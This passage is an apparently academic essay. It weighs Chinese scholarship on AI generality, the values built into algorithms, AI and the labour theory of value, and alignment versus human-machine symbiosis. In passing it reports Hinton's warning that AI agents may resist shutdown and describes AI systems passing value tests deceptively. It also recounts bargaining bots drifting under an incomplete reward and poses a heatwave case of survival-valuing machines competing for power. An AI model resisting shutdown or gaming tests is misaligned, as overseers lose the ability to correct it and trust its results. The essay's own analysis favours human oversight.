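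Yang also compares the course of AI to bubbles bursting in boiling water, which fits his own view better than Wang's because the bubbles are a break that comes from steady heating. His main example of a tool turning into an agent, the robot system RT-2, also fits his view better. Researchers at Google DeepMind took a model that had learned from images and text on the web and trained it further on a mixture of web data and records of robot movements. The robot could then handle unfamiliar objects, follow commands that were absent from its robot training, and work out which object might serve as a hammer. Yang sees a path to machine consciousness here, which goes well beyond the evidence. But RT-2 is some evidence against Wang's view, because broad training on web data gave a machine new abilities to act.

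### The range of the data

In step 2 of his argument, Wang says that digital intelligence excels within the range of its data, so it matters what that range is. Yuan retells Hinton's example of asking GPT-4 what a compost heap and an atom bomb have in common. GPT-4 answered that they differ in energy and time scale, but that compost makes heat faster as it gets hotter, and a bomb makes neutrons faster as it makes more of them. Hinton thinks that most people could not have found this similarity, and that the model found it because it stores information compactly, by coding different things in terms of their shared structure.

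Someone may have published the comparison before, so GPT-4 could have learned it from its training data. A clearer case would be a model that constructs a mathematical object nobody has described and proves that it has the required properties. The object would not have been in the data, even if the mathematics behind it was. Such a construction would break Wang's limit if "range" means what the data already contain. If "range" means whatever a system can reach from the data, the limit excludes very little. The construction would also be a problem for Wang if creativity is the mark of general AI, though he could fairly reply that human beings had posed the problem and that one proof, however deep, is little evidence of breadth.

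A model can also fail on cases well within the range. Yuan reports a 2024 experiment in which researchers had GPT-4 simulate a world described in text by working out how each action changed its state. GPT-4 was right only about 60% of the time on everyday tasks such as boiling water. LeCun welcomed the finding as a sign that language models are not world models. Others replied that scoring 60% without special training already makes GPT-4 a world model to some extent, and that later systems would do better.

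GPT-4's failure with a pan of water, despite its great breadth, supports Wang less than it at first appears to. People have written about boiling water countless times, so a shortage of text can hardly be the whole explanation. The model seems to have been limited more by its ability than by its data. The failure of one early system also can't show much about a claim that no amount of added generality will ever be enough.

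### What would count against Wang

Successes alone would not refute Wang, because he can count each one as more generality. A test needs a mark of general AI other than breadth. Liu Wei (2024), who is also sceptical about present methods, says in *通用人工智能的现实困境* that a general AI can do unlimited tasks, discovers tasks for itself in the situation it is in, and acts on its own values instead of being driven passively by data. The second criterion is the most useful. The first is breadth again, and no one could check an unlimited number of tasks. The third is hard to apply, since people also get their values from somewhere.

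Researchers could give a series of models that differ only in size and amount of data the records of a clinic they have never seen, with only the instruction to be useful. One model might correct the spelling, while another might detect that reminders are going to old addresses and that most patients who miss appointments have moved. Judges who don't know which model did what could score the results alongside those of a capable new employee. If the scores rose steadily with size until they matched the employee's, they would seriously undermine Wang's step 4, at least for this mark of general AI. If the models' breadth kept growing while these scores stayed flat, Wang would have a kind of evidence that his argument now lacks.

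He would also have to say beforehand which design changes amount to a new paradigm. Yuan mentions OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model trained to reason step by step before answering. It scored 83% on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the earlier GPT-4o scored 13%. o1 could be called a new paradigm, or the old one with more computing done at the time of answering. Yuan also cites the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who found that letting his poker program Libratus think for 20 seconds a hand improved its play as much as making the model 100,000 times larger. In poker at least, longer thinking could substitute for a larger model, even though the two look like different kinds of change.

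## Risks, human work and shared values between people and AI

Wang doubts that systems like ChatGPT will become general AI, but the danger that follows from his views does not depend on their doing so. It comes from the assumptions that people build into algorithms, including algorithms far simpler than ChatGPT. Wang never sets this out as an argument about risk, and his 2020 article is mostly hopeful in tone. Its premises are scattered through the text, but they fit together roughly like this:

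1. People increasingly live in a secondary world, which shapes their prospects more and more, and algorithms are the basic means of making it.
2. Any such world rests on stipulations that somebody sets in advance, and these carry values.
3. Algorithms are becoming more autonomous, so running them comes closer to making a world.
4. The stipulations range from the settings of a single information system to choices about the direction of human evolution.
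5. So a bad stipulation can affect how people exist and what they become.

Wang (2022) adds some support for steps 1 and 3 in an article on intelligent algorithms. He holds that these algorithms lead to the autonomous evolution of AI, and that they make the human environment intelligent by shaping society.

### A rule about relevance

Wang quotes his main example from a 2019 article by Lü Shan, who points out that algorithms lack the professional ethics of a gatekeeper such as a newspaper editor. If algorithms are to create a world for people by deciding what they see, Lü writes, they must not select information by relevance alone, and should also show people what is challenging or important.

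The passage closely follows a 2011 talk by the American activist Eli Pariser, who coined the term "filter bubble". Pariser spoke of algorithms that "curate the world for us", while Lü's Chinese text says that they create a world. "Curate" is the better word, because a news app selects among reports of events it did not cause. The example is therefore a weak case of world-making in Wang's sense, but a good case of a stipulation with consequences.

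Suppose a news app in a small town ranks stories by the chance that a resident will open them. A football rumour has a 30% chance and a report that the council may close the clinic has a 2% chance, so the clinic report never reaches the top of anyone's screen. The app also learns from what residents open. Since they never see the clinic report, the app gets no evidence that they might have wanted to read it.

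The designers could add a score for importance, from 0 to 1, and rank stories by

chance of opening + *w* × importance

where *w* is a weight that they choose. If the clinic report scores 0.9 for importance and the rumour 0.1, the report comes out ahead once *w* is above 0.35. No record of past clicks can tell the designers whether *w* should be 0.2 or 0.5, or who should award the scores for importance. This is what Wang means when he says that stipulations carry values, and on this point he is right.

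A missing stipulation can matter more when a system is autonomous. Wang mentions Facebook chatbots that people suspected of inventing their own language. In that 2017 experiment, the bots were learning to bargain with each other, and the researchers had rewarded them for good deals but not for keeping to English. The bots drifted into repetitive strings of words that no person would use. They showed little sign of a will of their own, but their drift is an example of what can happen when a system keeps adjusting itself to a rule that leaves something out.

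The argument is weakest where it moves from cases like these to human evolution. When the clinic closes, residents will notice, and they may find out why they had not heard about it. The primary world corrects the app, though late, and the designers can change *w* in an afternoon. Step 5 needs stipulations that are hard to detect or reverse. The best candidates are the remade bodies and mergers with machines that Wang envisions. If people built a mistaken idea of a good body into their children, it would be much harder to reverse than a ranking rule. But the app is no evidence that people will make such a mistake.

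### Neither misuse nor loss of control

Nobody in the example means any harm. It would be misuse if a councillor paid the app's owner to hide the clinic report. Better security or a law against bribery might stop the councillor, but neither would affect an honest designer who thought only relevance mattered.

The news app also stays under its designers' control, and it would do its damage by working exactly as intended. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton described a different danger in Shanghai in July 2025. *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* (Jin and Qian, 2025) reports that he said AI agents will want to survive and to achieve the goals that people give them. Such an agent might resist being switched off, a tendency the news app doesn't have.

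In *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, Yang (2025) distinguishes between the "existential problem" that philosophers discuss in relation to superintelligence, the "ontological risk" of social scientists and the "catastrophic risk" of scientists. Wang's risk seems closest to ontological risk, because it concerns the form that human life takes and could be serious even if nobody died. The countermeasures that Yang discusses for catastrophic risk include superalignment, which aims to keep systems more capable than people in line with human intentions. This would not be enough against Wang's risk, because a perfectly obedient superintelligence would carry out a bad stipulation even more thoroughly than the app does.

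The dangers can still combine, since a powerful agent might pursue a badly chosen goal and also resist correction. For his own part of the problem, Wang proposes an ethics of world-making, citing his 2019 article *大数据、人工智能和造世伦理*. In 2020 he insisted that this ethics cannot be a separate speciality, because ethical questions about created worlds have to be solved together with scientific and philosophical ones. The weight *w* partly supports this view, since a critic has to know how the ranking works to say what is wrong with it. But Wang does not say who should examine stipulations, or what should happen when the examiners disagree.

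### Labour that people should lose and labour they should keep

Wang is more hopeful about work. Marx and Engels wrote of abolishing labour, but Marx also expected labour to become life's first need. In the abstract of his 2024 article on their theory, Wang reconciles these ideas by distinguishing two kinds of labour. He argues that people should abolish repetitive labour, which makes work meaningless in digital jobs as much as in factories. As AI takes over this labour, he expects people to move from digital labour to what he calls information work, a free and creative activity that they will want to do for its own sake.

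Repetitive work isn't always meaningless. A clerk who copies addresses from one form to another would probably find the work meaningless, but a nurse who washes the same patient every morning also repeats herself, and the patient may value those visits more than anything else in the day. AI also doesn't take over tasks in order of how repetitive they are. Language models write stories and programs, while people still clean most hotel rooms, because a robot has difficulty working in a room full of other people's belongings.

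In the abstract of their 2025 article, Wang and Jiao argue that AI can create value. They reason that people have always put their powers into the things they make. A loom, for example, contains some of its inventors' skill. With general AI, they argue, people put creativity itself into a machine, so it can do more than pass on what its makers gave it.

"Value" here has Marx's meaning, the labour time that a society normally needs to make a product. In his theory, a machine passes on to its products the labour that went into making it as it wears out, but it adds no value of its own. Wang Shuixing (2021) keeps to this view in *人工智能的马克思劳动价值论审思*, arguing that human labour remains the only source of value and that AI creates none. He still shares the hope that free labour will become life's first need, so the hope does not depend on the claim about value.

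Suppose a designer needs ten hours to draw a pattern for a shirt, and a model produces one just as good in ten seconds. The pattern is new and useful, but that doesn't show that the model created value, because Marx distinguished usefulness from value. Wild berries are useful even though nobody worked to grow them. If the model does create value, Wang and Jiao need to say how much. If they count the ten hours it saves, the pattern keeps its old value, but in Marx's theory a quicker way of making something lowers its value. If they count the ten seconds, they have to explain why a second of computing should count the same as a second of a person's work.

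They could instead trace the model's contribution to the many people whose drawings trained it, and they do describe AI as an accumulation of human labour in material form. But then the model is passing on value that people created earlier, which is close to Wang Shuixing's view of machines. The 2025 claim is more convincing as a description of what is new about AI, which can produce patterns that nobody has drawn, than as an addition to the labour theory of value.

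### Who gains if AI does the creative work?

A studio employs ten designers at 3,000 a month each and takes in 50,000, which leaves the owner 20,000 if there are no other costs. The owner then rents an AI model for 5,000 and keeps two designers. If income stays the same, the owner's share rises to 39,000. Competition may later force the owner to give up some of this gain by lowering prices, and the company that owns the model may take some by raising the rent. The eight designers who were let go have time for free creative activity but no wages to live on.

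In *基于马克思的"机器体系"叙事逻辑建构智能时代新型人机关系*, Wang Yaqi (2026) recalls Marx's view that machinery embodies a society's general knowledge and raises its output, but also became a means of exploiting workers. Wang Shuixing says that AI will not end wage labour on its own, and that a technological revolution has to be combined with a social one. Wang Tianen, by contrast, calls the return of meaningful work a natural result of AI taking over repetitive labour in a 2024 abstract. The studio suggests that this return is natural only for people who have some other income.

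Either side in a dispute over the studio's profits could also use the claim that AI creates value. Marx traced profit to the unpaid part of the workers' labour. An owner who accepted Wang and Jiao's view could reply that the extra 19,000 came from the model and that the designers had no claim to it. But if the model is human creativity in material form, the many people whose work went into it might claim a share. Wang and Jiao's phrase fits this second argument fairly well, though they do not discuss distribution in their abstract.

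People can keep creating even if AI becomes creative. Chess engines have beaten every human champion for years, but people still play chess. Wang can therefore still hold that creative activity will be life's first need, as long as he drops any suggestion that the economy will need people to do it.

The 2025 claim about value is harder to reconcile with Wang's other article of that year, which denies that digital intelligence is becoming general AI. The abstract written with Jiao bases AI's power to create value on *general* AI, and it says that human activity has already taken the step to objectified creativity. If general AI does not exist yet, then ChatGPT does not create value, and the argument shows at most that some future system could. If ChatGPT already embodies human creativity, then Wang has to allow that it has gone some way towards general AI by a standard other than breadth.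 The first reading makes the two articles consistent, but the claim about value then has little to do with the systems that people now use at work.

### Where values enter

Value alignment (价值对齐) means making an AI system's aims and conduct agree with human values. Wang does not mention it in his 2020 article or in the abstracts of his articles on labour, value creation and generality. He also does not propose in these texts that people and AI should work out values together.

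His premises do imply, however, that alignment has to include the choice of what a system is for and what counts as success for it. Developers often train a model first and then adjust it by having people rate its answers. If values come in with the stipulations, this adjustment starts late. Raters could train the news app to describe every story politely and fairly, and it would still leave out the clinic.

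Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue (2026) make a similar point about existing methods in *逆向价值对齐困境下人工智能治理范式重构*. They argue that a system's data, design and even the structure of its algorithms already carry its makers' values. Developers who treat the system as neutral then add another set of values, which may cause an overload.

Sun and Wang Jue worry mainly that values can also pass from AI to people, which they call reverse value alignment. They describe three stages. The first is deception, when a system passes its tests without sharing the values they test for, or when a company advertises it as ethical without checking. In the second, people come to rely on the system and hand over some of their own judgement. In the last, which they call reverse colonization, people give priority to whatever fits a machine's way of thinking and neglect what nobody can calculate. They compare the process to Hegel's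 story of the master who becomes dependent on his servant.

Their evidence for the later stages is thin. They note that people learn to phrase requests to suit the machine, but people also speak slowly to foreigners without adopting their values. A better test would give a random half of a large group an AI adviser for a year and compare the two halves' moral opinions before and after. Even a clear difference would not show that the influence was harmful, since people also change their minds after hearing a good argument. Wang's soft fusion, in which people and models shape each other through conversation, is much the same process described more favorably. The two views probably differ over whether people can notice the influence and reject it.

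### Symbiosis instead of alignment

Xia Yonghong (2025), in *人工智能伦理治理范式*, thinks alignment is the wrong goal for very advanced AI because people have no single set of values to align it with, and their values change over time. Trying to impose one set could entrench whichever values are already dominant, or give more power to the people who operate the machines.

He also objects on technical grounds that much of what people know about right conduct is unwritten skill, such as knowing how far to stand from a stranger in a lift. Even a machine with plenty of facts has to work out which of them matter. Xia retells the philosopher Daniel Dennett's story of a robot sent to fetch a battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon, so the robot pulls out both. A second robot is still working out the consequences of its action, including any effect on the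 colour of the walls, when the bomb goes off. The bomb also goes off while a third robot is sorting relevant consequences from irrelevant ones.

Xia's remedy is to give machines vulnerable bodies, an idea he takes from work on embodied and "enactive" AI. A creature that can die has to distinguish what is good for it from what is bad, and on this view all meaning and value start with that distinction. But such a machine would develop its own values, which might be hostile to people. Xia therefore proposes value symbiosis, which has two principles. The first, mutual benefit, means that people and machines each do better because the other flourishes. The second, mutual recognition, means that each accepts that the other has worth in itself, not only as a tool.

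The technical objection has become weaker since Xia submitted the article in March 2024. Current language models have no bodies, yet they can explain how to behave in a lift and recognize that the bomb is on the wagon. They still can't nurse a patient by hand. But if models can learn most of the relevant common sense from text and pictures, there is much less reason to build machines that fear for their own survival, and good reason not to. Xia is aware of the danger. He describes a spiral in which each innovation solves one risk and creates another, and he doesn't claim that symbiosis would end it.

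His practical suggestions also depend on people being in charge at the start, because designers would have to impose them. He proposes that machines prefer deserts to sunny fields, and do the sweeping and bricklaying while people write poems and do philosophy. People would generate the electricity that machines need, and no superintelligence would be allowed to control the production of every resource or become more general than people. But a superintelligence could almost certainly learn to run a power station, so the mutual dependence would last only as long as people could enforce it.

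*人工智能价值对齐中的元价值规范探析* (2026) replies to Xia's proposal. It argues that bottom-up approaches such as symbiosis cannot replace norms set from the top down, and it proposes a higher-order norm to govern the others. Under this norm, people and machines must live together in a way that could hold universally. Every particular goal or way of acting is incomplete and open to revision, but anyone who wants to revise one must give the fullest reasons possible. This leaves room for symbiosis within alignment, and it improves on Xia's proposal because it at least specifies how a change of values should proceed.

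Sun and Wang Jue also accept mutual recognition and call for a structure with two subjects, people and AI. But they would limit how long an AI system operates, what it can do, how many resources it uses and how much influence it has. For the time limit, they suggest a function that reduces a system's performance or its weight in decisions as it ages. If the weight halved every year, for example, it would fall to an eighth after three years. It is odd to call the two subjects equal when people set a time limit for AI and not the reverse. Sun and Wang Jue concede that the equality exists only at the level of ideas.

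### Who decides in a conflict?

In a hypothetical town, people live alongside machines of the kind Xia describes. During a heatwave, the power station can supply 10 megawatts, but homes and the clinic need 8 to keep old people safe, and the machines need 5 to stay alive. The machines value their own survival and that of their community, and sincerely believe it matters as much as anyone else's.

Mutual benefit gives both sides a reason to avoid ruining each other, but it does not settle how to divide the electricity. Mutual recognition may make the dispute harder to resolve, because each side now accepts that the other's loss is real. Xia's design also raises the stakes, because a machine that depends on its particular body, as a living thing does, might not come back after the power cut. An ordinary language model would survive as a file on a disk, and the town could start it again in the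 autumn.

The higher-order norm would require the machines to give reasons if they wanted more than their usual share, and the town to give reasons for refusing. This is useful because the machines might point out that the town could save 3 megawatts by closing its ice rink. If no such saving is available, somebody still has to judge whether the reasons are good enough. The norm sets conditions for the decision but doesn't specify who makes it. Sun and Wang Jue's limits would settle the matter in advance. If the machines were capped at 2 megawatts, for example, the people who set the cap would have made the decision.

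Wang's emphasis on stipulations is useful here, even though he offers no rule for such cases. By the time the heatwave comes, people have already made the important choices about whether to build machines that can die, how much power to promise them, and who controls the switch. AI systems could share some of that work by proposing rules and finding faults in them. But as long as people cannot reliably check what an AI system values, they should keep the final decision, because they might be unable to take back authority they gave the machines by mistake. People may then wrong machines that have real interests, which is a further reason not to build such machines.

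"People" is also too vague an answer. If the company that owns the machines also runs the power station, it may keep them running while the clinic overheats, and say it is respecting the machines' values. The town would need a council or court that could overrule the company, and residents would need to hear about the problem in time to complain.
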